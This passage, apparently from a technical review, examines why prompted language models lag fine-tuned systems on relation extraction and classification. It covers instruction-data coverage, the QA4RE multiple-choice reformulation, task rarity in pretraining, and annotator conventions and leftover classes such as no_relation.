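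Three of Tülu 3's sources do include such tasks. One is a later, larger version of FLAN. Another is SciRIFF, which Wadden and colleagues made by converting 54 human-annotated datasets, many of them for information extraction. The third, TableGPT, contains tasks on tables. All three are also in the mixture for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a fully open model that the Allen Institute for AI described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

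| Source | Examples in Tülu 3 | Examples in Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 89,828 (9.9%) | 89,981 (4.2%) |
| SciRIFF | 9,719 (1.1%) | 4,557 (0.2%) |
| TableGPT | 4,962 (0.5%) | 5,000 (0.2%) |
| Whole mixture | 911,782 | 2,152,112 |

The share of these sources fell by more than half, mostly because the rest of the mixture grew. Olmo 3's developers added 310,572 examples of reasoning with checkable answers, 227,579 of using software tools and 159,882 logic puzzles, among other things.

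If the FLAN part has the same mix of tasks as FLAN-T5's 1,836, fewer than 0.5% of its examples, or fewer than about 450, are relation extraction. That is at most 0.05% of Tülu 3 and 0.02% of Olmo 3 Instruct. This rough estimate assumes that every task contributes equally many examples, and it leaves out SciRIFF, which also contains relation extraction.

However, SciRIFF's tasks are not much like TACRED. Wadden and colleagues held out nine of them for testing. In one, the model writes out the treatment, comparison, outcome and effect that a clinical trial reports, with no long list of relations to choose from. In others, it finds mentions of six types of biomedical entity, or picks the purposes of a citation from a list of seven. The other 45 tasks may include larger label sets, but all of SciRIFF supplies fewer than 10,000 of the examples counted in either mixture.

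The labels that Djuhera and colleagues attached to individual examples don't show how rare such tasks are. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assign every conversation to one of 12 categories, such as mathematics, editing and role playing. None of the 12 is classification or extraction, so a request to name the relation between two people would probably be labeled "information seeking" or "others". The "others" category holds about 3% of Tülu 3 and 0.1% of SmolTalk.

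The same problem arises with the mixture in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models. Of the mixture's 874 million tokens, 80.1% are general instruction following, 4.0% are structured output, such as filling in a fixed format, and 0.03% are summarisation. The paper lists nine categories, which cover 92% of the tokens, and neither classification nor extraction is among them. Some extraction may well be in the structured output or the general instructions.

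### Why developers leave such tasks out

Olmo 3's developers chose their data by a method that gives little reason to include relation extraction. They started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, trained a model on each combination and compared the models on a set of benchmarks. Adding FLAN, for instance, raised the average score from 29.0 to 30.3, mainly by improving results on reasoning problems and school mathematics.

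Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and following precise instructions. None tests relation extraction or choosing among dozens of labels. A data source that improved only these last two abilities would have shown no benefit in the trials, so adding more examples from it would have seemed wasteful.

The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers got even less of this data. Its main instruction mixture of about 2.3 million examples includes neither FLAN nor SciRIFF. They appear only in a smaller second stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Of the 200,000 prompts in that stage, 19,660 come from FLAN and 2,253 from SciRIFF. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the reasoning model produced by the first stage, so it trained on that stage's mixture as well as its own.

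### Instruction data before instruction tuning

A count of the final mixture leaves out training data from earlier stages. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had about 17 billion tokens of FLAN in the data for an earlier stage. That is nearly 20 times the size of Tucano 2's entire instruction mixture. If relation extraction made up even 0.1% of those tokens, the model would have trained on 17 million tokens of it before instruction tuning.

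Other developers also mix instructions into pretraining. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model, including instruction and reasoning data for mathematics in the last part of pretraining. Hugging Face also reports that it trained the model only on public datasets, so an outsider could in principle search all of them for relation extraction and large label sets. Searching more than 10 trillion tokens would be a large job, but searching only the instruction data would be a much smaller one.

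### What closed models have seen

Outside researchers can't run such a search for the leading commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues note that most of the data for this stage of training is not public, even for many models whose weights anyone can download. In 2022, OpenAI published a rough breakdown, in ten categories, for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues put question answering at around 12–15% of the tasks. But OpenAI kept the prompts private, so nobody outside the company could check how many involved extraction.

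Researchers can therefore measure the coverage gap only for open instruction mixtures. The claim that GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw little relation extraction in training is an extrapolation from other developers' data. Business customers often want facts extracted from documents, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained on many thousands of examples of this task.

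## Does missing instruction data cause the shortfall?

Missing instruction data may be part of the cause, but nobody has shown this directly. In the main experiment, from 2023, rewording relation extraction as a multiple-choice question raised the average F1 of six language models by 3 to 9 points. But the rewording also changed how the prompt described each label, and most of the best OpenAI model's gain on TACRED depended on that change. Other experiments suggest that models can follow many kinds of instruction that were missing from their tuning data, and that a task's frequency in pretraining also matters.

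### Relation extraction as a multiple-choice question

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the 2023 explanation, reasoned that a model should do better at a rare task if the prompt makes it look like a common one. They chose question answering, the most common task type in the four collections they had counted, and called the method QA4RE.

QA4RE starts from a template for each relation, a short sentence with gaps for the two entities, such as "X is the spouse of Y" for per:spouse. Zhang and colleagues took their templates from earlier work on small models. One of their examples contains "Amanda Knox of Seattle is being cross-examined by prosecutors", with Amanda Knox and Seattle marked as the entities.

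The method then drops every relation that does not fit the entity types. This leaves the same four candidates that TACRED's crowd workers saw for a person and a city, and the prompt offers them as lettered options with the names filled in:

- A. Amanda Knox was born in the city Seattle
- B. Amanda Knox died in the city Seattle
- C. Amanda Knox lives in the city Seattle
- D. Amanda Knox has no known relations to Seattle

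The prompt ends with the question of which option can be inferred from the sentence, and the model answers with one letter. C fits best because "of Seattle" suggests where she lives.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a plain prompt that listed the relations by label name, gave the sentence and the two entities, and asked for the relationship. They dropped the ill-fitting relations from both prompts, so a shorter list does not explain any difference between them. For most of the OpenAI models, they also restricted the output to the listed labels or letters, so off-list answers can't explain any difference for those models either.

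### Gains on most models

The tests used TACRED, its two corrected versions (TACREV and Re-TACRED) and SemEval, with 1,000 random test items from each. Because the first three share a source, the results are less independent than results from four unrelated datasets would be. SemEval does not give entity types, so each of its questions had all 19 options. The table shows micro-F1 over the positive relations, out of 100, averaged over the four datasets.

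| Model | Plain prompt | QA4RE |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | 22.3 | 14.9 |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 39.8 | 43.9 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 43.2 | 45.9 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 (OpenAI) | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| FLAN-T5 XL, 3B (Google) | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, 11B (Google) | 46.5 | 55.1 |

QA4RE scored higher in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, excluding text-davinci-001, which Zhang and colleagues treated separately. It also helped three smaller FLAN-T5 models, although all three did worse on SemEval's 19-way questions. The average score of the smallest, which has 80 million parameters, rose from 19.5 to 25.0.

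The new wording raised text-davinci-003's score on TACRED from 48.1 to 59.4. The best trained encoders that Christou and Tsoumakas cite score 71 and 73 there, so the new wording closed roughly half of the gap.

Two results fit the hypothesis particularly well. FLAN-T5 is the only family in the test whose training tasks are public, and very few of them are relation extraction. Its two largest models gained about as much from QA4RE as text-davinci-003 did, and more than the other OpenAI models. Text-davinci-001, an early model that Zhang and colleagues describe as lacking strong instruction tuning, got worse with QA4RE. They conclude that QA4RE works because it uses the question-answering ability that models gained from instruction tuning.

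### Familiar task or clearer options?

QA4RE turns relation extraction into a familiar type of task, has the model answer with a single letter instead of a label, and describes each relation in an ordinary sentence about the people or places in question. A gain from the last two changes would be weak evidence that missing instruction data causes the shortfall.

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by adding the templates to the plain prompt as explanations, such as "Entity 1 was born in the city Entity 2" next to per:city_of_birth. On TACRED, text-davinci-003 gained 1.7 points, code-davinci-002 gained 0.5 and text-davinci-002 lost 3.9. They concluded that the gains come mainly from the question format, not the explanations.

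Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They ran QA4RE on TACRED with four sets of templates. Two sets describe the relation properly, so that org:top_members/employees becomes "X is a high level member of Y" or "X is a chairman/president/director of Y". The other two only repeat the label name, as in "The relation between X and Y is top members or employees". The results for text-davinci-003, combined with the explanation test, are:

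| | Plain prompt | Lettered options with names filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 48.1 | 48.7 and 50.1 |
| Proper descriptions | 49.8 | 56.6 and 59.4 |

The familiarity of question answering can't be the whole explanation. Multiple-choice questions whose options only repeat the label names should be just as familiar to the model, but they added only 0.6 and 2.0 points, compared with 8.5 and 11.3 for options with proper descriptions. Descriptions without the question format added 1.7 points. Most of the improvement came from combining the two, perhaps because a model can check "Amanda Knox lives in the city Seattle" against a sentence more easily than a label name or an abstract definition.

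The models also improved in different ways. When TACRED was reworded as lettered questions, FLAN-T5 XXL found 83% of the true relations instead of 48%, but the share of the relations it named that were correct fell from 52% to 41%, which implies that it named more than twice as many as before. Text-davinci-003 named about 12% fewer relations, and more of them were correct. It also got better at telling whether there was any relation at all, with F1 on that decision rising from 72.8 to 78.4. A change in how readily a model answers no_relation can move F1 a lot on TACRED, where most items carry that label.

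Adding a few worked examples to each prompt did not make up for the plain prompt's weakness. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, text-davinci-003's score fell from 48.1 to 46.2 with the plain prompt and rose from 59.4 to 62.0 with QA4RE.

### Which models had been instruction-tuned?

If QA4RE works because of practice during instruction tuning, models with more of that practice should gain more. The OpenAI models do not follow this pattern neatly. text-davinci-001 lost 7.4 points even though it had trained on human-written demonstrations of following instructions. code-davinci-002 gained 4.1 points but seems to have had no instruction tuning. A copy of OpenAI's notes on its models, saved on scuttle.klotz.me, lists it as "a base model", meaning one that has only been pretrained. The same notes describe text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model built on code-davinci-002, and it gained only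 2.7 points.

So a model can gain from QA4RE without instruction tuning. The models may have learned to handle multiple-choice questions in pretraining, since exams and quizzes are common on the web. Another possibility is that a model needs a certain level of ability to use the options. With a plain prompt, text-davinci-001 scored about half as high as the later OpenAI models, so it may have been too weak to benefit from any wording.

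### Entailment, a common task that did not help

Relation extraction can be made to resemble other common tasks besides question answering, such as textual entailment. Zhang and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the sentence and one filled-in template at a time, and asked whether the template followed from the sentence. They took the relation with the highest probability of entailment, or no_relation if none reached 0.5. The average F1 was 35.0, compared with 47.6 for the plain prompt and 55.8 for QA4RE.

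The entailment version should also have helped if resembling a common task were enough and entailment is common in the training data. Zhang and colleagues counted only relation extraction and question answering in the four collections, and nobody seems to have published entailment's share of each. Entailment is one of the largest types among the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, so it is probably more common than relation extraction in that collection. But Zhang and colleagues tried the entailment version only on text-davinci-003, whose training data is private. FLAN-T5 would have been a better test because its training tasks are public.

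They give two reasons for the low score. First, 0.5 is a poor threshold for a language model, so many true relations were classified as no_relation, and it is hard to find a better threshold without labelled examples. Second, the model judges each relation without seeing the alternatives, so its preference for some relations over others has more influence on the final choice.

Both reasons are plausible, and neither involves how often the model was trained on entailment. If these procedural details can cause a 13-point drop, they might also explain an 8-point gain.

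Results from DeBERTa, a small encoder, give some support to the idea of recasting an unfamiliar task as a familiar one. DeBERTa was trained on entailment and not on relation extraction, yet it averaged 50.1 with a similar procedure, better than text-davinci-003 with the plain prompt, although its templates matched those of the language models on only two of the four datasets. This shows that training on one task can carry over to another. But DeBERTa's performance depended heavily on the wording of the templates, and its score on TACRED ranged from about 55 with the best set to 17 with the worst.

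A question format can also help a model that has trained on the task. *CACER* (2024), a study of relations in notes on cancer patients, fine-tuned several models with marker-based and question-based prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the question format had the highest F1, although it was not significantly better than two encoder-based systems. Missing training data can't explain any advantage for the question format in this study, because every fine-tuned model had trained on the task.

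The direct test is to train two copies of a model on instruction data that differs only in whether it includes relation extraction, then give both the plain prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain any of the instruction-tuned models, so they could compare only prompts on those models. Later studies that add extraction tasks to the training data come closer to this test.

### No rerun on a current model

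OpenAI's models have changed a great deal since 2023, but nobody seems to have compared QA4RE with a plain prompt on a model from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues' project page lists results only for models from the 2023 paper.

*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, August 2025) lists scores for QA4RE with text-davinci-003 on eight datasets. Four of these scores come from the 2023 paper, so they don't replicate its results, and two of the four are from the wrong row. The scores of 67.3 on Re-TACRED and 44.1 on SemEval belong to FLAN-T5 XXL, while text-davinci-003 scored 61.2 and 43.3.

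The other four are new and range from 51.7 on SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, to 61.8 on the New York Times data. Yang and colleagues don't report the same model's results with a plain prompt, so we can't tell from these scores how much the format helped.

A plain prompt on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters averaged 37.8 over the eight datasets. Its main weakness was the no-relation class. On SciERC, it named a relation in 1,430 of the 1,475 items that had none, or 96.9%. The 72-billion-parameter version still did so in 86.9%. SciERC has only seven relations besides no_relation, so a long list of labels isn't the reason. QA4RE did better with text-davinci-003, at 48.3% on SciERC and 40.6% on TACRED, but the models differ, so the better figures may not be due to the format.

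In Christou and Tsoumakas's results, GPT-5.4 scored 53 on TACRED with a bare list of labels, less than text-davinci-003 scored with QA4RE about three years earlier. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 had a harder version of the task. It had to choose among all 42 labels without knowing the entity types, while QA4RE offered only the relations that fit. Even so, the result suggests that the way a prompt presents the labels could still change the score by several points. Running GPT-5.4 with QA4RE on the same items would test this.

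Christou and Tsoumakas also write that SumAsk, another method that turns relation extraction into question answering, lets ChatGPT rival trained systems on TACRED without any examples. Yang and colleagues list SumAsk's score as 79.6, well above the best trained encoders. But this score may not be comparable with the others, because a program that always answers no_relation would score 78.6 if the F1 counted that label.

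### How many different instructions are enough?

The coverage explanation assumes that a model does badly on tasks missing from its instruction data. But instruction tuning is meant to make models handle tasks outside that data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (not the QA4RE group) studied when this works in a small artificial setting, first described in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024).

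Zhang, Wang and Charton trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on a million examples in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. The rule "aa → bac", for example, turns "caaba" into "cbacba" by replacing the first "aa" and leaving the other letters unchanged. They then tested the model on 100,000 examples with rules it had never seen. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

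Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. The result was similar when some rules did not apply to their string and the model had to decide whether to change the input or copy it. With too few rules, the models copied everything.

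Real instruction data has many examples of some tasks and few of others, so Zhang, Wang and Charton also varied how evenly they spread examples across rules. An uneven spread did little harm with 10,000 rules or more, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules dropped steeply once the spread became too uneven.

Their three accounts of the study disagree about where this drop begins. The first says only that it happens when the distribution is "too uneven". The second, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), puts it where a shape parameter is "larger than 0.2", but soon afterwards explains it by what happens when the parameter "falls below 0.2". The third, *Only-IF* (2024), says that accuracy drops when the parameter exceeds 0.2. Both later versions give the same formula for the distribution:

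f(x) = αx^(α − 1)

Here α is the shape parameter and x runs from 0 for the most common rule to 1 for the rarest. With α = 1, every rule is equally common. As α falls towards zero, the common rules take a larger share. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 rules, the most common rule makes up about 25% of the examples and the rarest 0.02%. The drop therefore presumably happens below 0.2, not above it.

Zhang, Wang and Charton attribute the drop to the rare rules being hardly visible to the model, so that it effectively trains on fewer than 500 rules. The formula casts some doubt on this, because at α = 0.2 even the rarest rule would have about 200 examples out of a million, far more than the handful that was enough when the rules were equally common. The few very common rules may instead cause the drop by dominating the training.

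The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. In one test, models trained only on rules that used strings with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", could apply new rules of the same kind but failed completely on less regular ones. Models trained on a mixture of three such patterns could also apply less regular rules, but only if the training data included thousands of rules. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 similarly needed many different instructions before it could handle new ones on a harder task, which was to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement.

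These results suggest that a model doesn't need to practise every task, because training on enough varied tasks also helps with new ones. FLAN-T5 was trained on 1,836 tasks, well above the threshold of 400 rules, but that threshold can't be applied to real data because a rewriting rule is much simpler than a task. Variety also helped only with rules similar to the training rules. If relation extraction with 42 labels is unlike anything in the training mixture, a thousand other tasks may not help with it.

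### Instruction following after training on poems

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much models need to practise following instructions by training them in ways that should have been too narrow to teach it. They compared the results with ordinary instruction tuning, using two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and OLMo. A language model judged which of two answers to a user's request was better, with an adjustment for length, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time against their instruction-tuned versions.

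In the first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from 1,030 examples and trained the models on the answers alone. These models never saw which answer went with which request, yet they won about 43% of the time.

In the second, they trained models on a single kind of task.

| Training data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
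| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems could still write a recipe or a biography when asked, and it wrote them in the normal style. The models learned very little from chess games, which contain almost no ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% from the untuned Llama 2 by adjusting its output with three hand-written rules. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens.

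Their explanation is that pretrained models already know which answers suit which requests but usually generate something else, such as more questions. The untuned Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to the answer to another request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that several Llama and Mistral models learned to follow instructions from data that contained none, and that it found no hidden instructions that could explain this. Hewitt and colleagues also cite Kung and Peng's *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), which found that removing either the task descriptions or the examples from the training data hurt models less than expected.

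All this makes it harder to believe that a model can't do a task simply because its instruction data lacks it. But the experiments measure something different from relation extraction. Many different recipes can be acceptable, while a classifier has to pick the one label that matches the answer key. The narrowly trained models' win rate of 23% is also far from equal quality, so they still lacked something that broad tuning gives. Finally, recipes are common in pretraining data, but text in which someone chooses among 42 relations between two marked names is probably much rarer, so the same approach may not work for relation extraction.

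### Tasks that are rare in pretraining

If pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, how often a task appears in pretraining data may matter more than how often it appears in instruction data. McCoy and colleagues argue for something close to this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reason that because a language model learns to predict the next word of internet text, this training should still affect its behavior when people use it for something else. They predict that a model will do worse on a rare task than on a common one, even if the two are equally complex. For example, sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order is no more complex than sorting it into alphabetical order, but people do it less often.

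Training a model to reason reduces this effect but doesn't seem to remove it. A follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On many task pairs o1 did equally well on the common and the rare version, for example 100% and 99.9% on a task involving acronyms. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, so the researchers also tried harder examples. On less probable texts, o1 decoded a common type of cipher more accurately than a rare one. They conclude that how common a task is affects o1 in at least some cases, but that the effect may appear only when the examples are hard enough. GPT-5.4 scores well below 100% on relation extraction, so near-perfect scores would not hide such an effect there.

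Earlier evidence for this kind of dependence comes from arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) examined GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose pretraining data is public. The model multiplied numbers more accurately if they appeared more often in that data. This is a correlation, and it concerns the frequency of the numbers rather than of the task, which was always multiplication.

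A controlled experiment has shown the effect for whole tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain and mixed them into pretraining data at chosen frequencies. Each example consisted of two tokens and an answer. One task was to compare the tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them as numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorising.

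They then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on tasks that ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. A batch is the text that a model processes between two updates of its weights. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

Huang and colleagues explain this by competition for space inside the model. In a simplified version, each task consists of features the model can learn, and the value of a feature is

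value of a feature = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

A model with room for N features learns the N most valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, that each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and that a feature's value is its importance times its task's share of the data. The common task's first four features are then worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A model with room for four features will learn nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, but one with room for five will learn the rare task's most important feature.

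How the examples are spaced during training also matters. When a small model trains on a rare task, its weights change a little, but the common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. Larger models keep more of it. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave models the same total number of examples at different intervals, and found that one example in every batch worked better than 100 examples in every hundredth batch.

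This helps explain how a model with half a billion parameters can do well at relation extraction after fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the task no longer has to share the model's capacity with everything else in its web training data. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it with fewer resources than building a larger model would.

The experiment is less informative about models like GPT-5.4. Its tasks are three-token puzzles, its largest model has 4 billion parameters, and it covers pretraining but not instruction tuning. If the mechanism also holds at larger sizes, the biggest models should retain much rarer tasks than any model in the experiment, which would make rarity a weaker explanation for their shortfall. But nobody outside the companies that train these models knows how rare relation extraction is in their pretraining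 data. Huang and colleagues invented new tasks partly because natural ones are hard to count, since the same task can appear in many forms.

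## Do models miss the annotators' rules?

Models often miss the annotators' rules, but adding such rules to the prompt has recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Annotation conventions are choices made by the people who built a dataset, and general instruction tuning can't teach a model choices it has never seen. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the shortfalls of Jev, a typed decision model, to unstated conventions more often than to any other cause. Models do especially badly on leftover classes such as "unknown", and some follow a label's name even when the prompt defines it differently.

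### Labels that mean more than their names

One of the 46 test sets in that study has 900 social media posts and six labels for kinds of implicit hate speech. The annotators gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to 150 posts, while Jev gave it to 85, apparently because it applied the name literally. The annotators also used the label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. For example, a hypothetical post that praises a hate group as a brotherhood and threatens nobody could get this label. Jev's macro-F1 was 41.9 out of 100, while the published method, which had trained on labelled posts, scored 60.0.

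Another example comes from the test on Reddit advice, which Jev also lost. A user asks how to get around a newspaper's paywall, and a reply suggests copying the article into a document. The annotators marked this reply "unsafe" because the label in this dataset covers socially inappropriate behaviour as well as harm. Someone who knew only the words "safe" and "unsafe" might well have called the reply safe.

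A more capable model would not necessarily do better on such items unless its pretraining data included the dataset or its guidelines. Consistent with this, Šuppa and Kopčan ran typed decision models from three other companies on 17 test sets with a suspected convention, and these models also scored below the published method on all 17. This is weak evidence, though, because the models tended to fail on the same test sets as Jev whatever the suspected cause.

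### Causes of 34 shortfalls

Jev scored below the published method on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan gave each of them one main cause.

| Main cause | Test sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation convention that the label name does not state | 18 | Hate speech, stance of tweets, essay scores |
| Very large or opaque label set | 4 | Medical-device codes, computer-attack techniques |
| Probabilities too coarse for the published method | 1 | Requests to a virtual assistant |
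| Other or unclear | 11 | Relations in news sentences, reading difficulty |

A language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them, keeping 27 of the 34 (Cohen's kappa 0.67, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.86). The kappa overstates how reliable the causes are, because the researcher was checking a draft and did not assign the causes independently. Of the 18 conventions, five have a cause rated high confidence, seven medium and three low. The other three seem to be cases where the researcher overruled the draft.

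Šuppa and Kopčan fixed their criteria in advance, but the criteria for a convention are broad. A test set qualified if the meaning of its labels depended on the dataset's guidelines, which is true to some degree of most datasets. It also qualified if accuracy recovered with an optimised prompt that stated a convention. Optimised prompts are rewritten by an automated search that uses labelled examples and changes many things at once, so the recovery may not come from the convention.

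The causes also overlap. The 352 relations in Wikipedia sentences count as a convention problem in the table, but they also meet the criterion for a very large label set. TACRED is not in the analysis because Šuppa and Kopčan did not hold the licence for it. It has conventions of this kind, such as the rule that former spouses count as spouses, but nobody has measured how many of GPT-5.4's errors on TACRED they explain.

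### Adding the rules to the prompt

If missing rules cause errors, stating them should help. To test this, Šuppa and Kopčan took 20 optimised prompts that state a convention and had a language model mark the sentences that do so. One of them checked the result, and they added the final 65 sentences to the plain prompts. The prompts with and without these sentences both included a correction, fitted on labelled examples, for how often Jev picks each label.

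Adding the sentences that state the conventions raised the score by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The full optimised prompts raised it by 14.4 points, so the stated conventions account for about a sixth of that gain. Deleting the sentences from the optimised prompts lowered the score by only 1.3 points. That drop was not statistically significant, and it was not clearly larger than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text.

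The effect of the added sentences varied widely between tasks. When Jev classified tweets as for, against or neutral towards a target, two of the three sets of added sentences raised its score by more than 9 points. On the hate-speech posts, which illustrate the explanation best, one set lowered the score by 0.8 points and the other raised it by 2.5, and neither change was significant.

These results weaken the explanation, but the test may understate the role of conventions. The search generated its sentences from Jev's errors, so it may have missed the rule the annotators followed. Optimised prompts can also convey a convention without stating it. Some include labelled examples similar to the item, and all of them pass Jev's answers through a small classifier trained on the dataset's labels.

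Quoting the annotators' rule in the prompt may not be enough, as a task on the order of events in news articles shows. The model decides whether one event came before, after or during another, or whether the order is vague. The guidelines tell annotators to choose a specific order only if they are 80% confident that the writer meant readers to infer it. The plain prompt quoted this rule, but Jev still scored 54, compared with 69 for the published method. Correcting how often Jev picked each label raised its score to 60 with the same prompt. The best prompt from one run of the search scored 62. It no longer mentioned the 80% threshold and described the vague option as the case where the position of one event relative to the other "is not given".

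So the convention in this dataset was more or less stated. Jev lacked a sense of how readily the annotators called an order vague, and labelled examples show that much better than a percentage does. Conventions that fit in a sentence or two therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall on these tasks. The experiment can't show how much of the rest comes from habits the annotators never wrote down.

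### Leftover classes

Many label sets include a class for items that fit nowhere else. Its name is little help in deciding when to use it, because that depends on where the annotators drew the limits of all the other classes.

An extreme case is the "Unknown" attack type in the Global Terrorism Database, which has more than 200,000 incidents. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared language models with fine-tuned models on 2,000 of these incidents. The language models received a list of nine attack types and a description of each event, with no examples. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash matched the fine-tuned models with an F1 of 0.95. On "Unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03, Gemini 0.07 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.09, while two fine-tuned encoders scored 0.61 and 0.65.

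Rarity can't explain this, because "Unknown" is the third most common of the nine types and makes up about 11% of incidents in the full test set. A program that always answered "Unknown" would get an F1 of about 0.2 on such data, higher than any of the three language models got.

This one class has a large effect on the overall result. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.602 and that of the best encoder, ConfliBERT, was 0.708. If Gemini had matched ConfliBERT on "Unknown" and changed nowhere else, its macro-F1 would have been:

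0.602 + (0.65 − 0.07) ÷ 9 = 0.666

That would close about 60% of the gap.

Meher attributes the failure to the class itself. Incidents are "Unknown" because they lack distinguishing features, and a model can't learn what the coders meant by the word without labelled examples. This is plausible, but the prompt gave no definitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sentence about when to use "Unknown" would have helped. The class is also hard for trained models. On the full test set, ConfliBERT found only 55% of the "Unknown" incidents and classified many of the others as armed assaults.

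In relation extraction, the leftover class is no-relation, which also has to cover sentences that state a relation missing from the list. If a sentence says that two people are neighbours, the right answer in TACRED is no_relation. The annotators also had to decide how much evidence is enough, for example whether "Amanda Knox of Seattle" states where she lives. A model given only the names of the 41 relations has to guess what they decided.

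Ma, Li and Zhang (2023) observed in *Chain of Thought with Explicit Evidence Reasoning for Few-shot Relation Extraction* that language models handle this answer badly, citing, among other works, a 2022 study of GPT-3 on biomedical text by Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 showed that newer models still struggle with it.

Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by using FewRel, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences without a no-relation class, and telling the model to choose one of the listed relations. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 one example of each candidate relation, each with a few lines of reasoning about the entities and the evidence. The model was right 97.4% of the time with five candidates and 92.1% with ten, compared with 97.0% and 94.0% for the best system trained on the full dataset. A simple prompt without the reasoning reached 96.2% and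 89.2%.

A prompted model from 2022 could therefore keep up with trained systems when one of the listed relations was always right. But the small Qwen3 model that Chakma and colleagues tested did badly on the few-shot version of TACRED, where usually none of the candidates is right. The comparison is loose because the models, texts and measures all differ, but it suggests that deciding whether any listed relation applies is harder for a language model than deciding which one does.

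The wording of a leftover option can matter too. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) generated customer-support tickets and rules, such as escalating a ticket if a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. The model had to choose between two options, A and B. One was defined by the rule, and the other either as "none of the above applies" or as the explicit opposite of the rule.

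Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 76% of the time with the catch-all definition and 91% with the explicit one. Azizi and colleagues conclude that models prefer whichever option has the more specific definition. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version did better with the catch-all definition (70%) and was at chance with the explicit one. These figures come from comparing the probabilities of the two options. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote out its answer instead, it scored 93% with the catch-all definition and 95% with the explicit one, so the choice of definition made little difference.

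### Names against definitions

Azizi and colleagues also tested whether models use the definitions in a prompt. They used 833 items from three tasks, one on the sentiment of film reviews and two on whether one sentence follows from another. They removed or swapped the names and definitions of the options and measured the accuracy of open typed decision models. The table shows two of these models, LAYA and VON, each with about 400 million parameters.

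| What the prompt contained | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions, with options called A, B and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Each definition under another class's name | 13.6% | 85.1% |

When the names are informative, LAYA does just as well without the definitions, so it makes little use of them. It can use them, since it reaches 79.7% with arbitrary names. But when a name and its definition conflict, it follows the name and is nearly always wrong.

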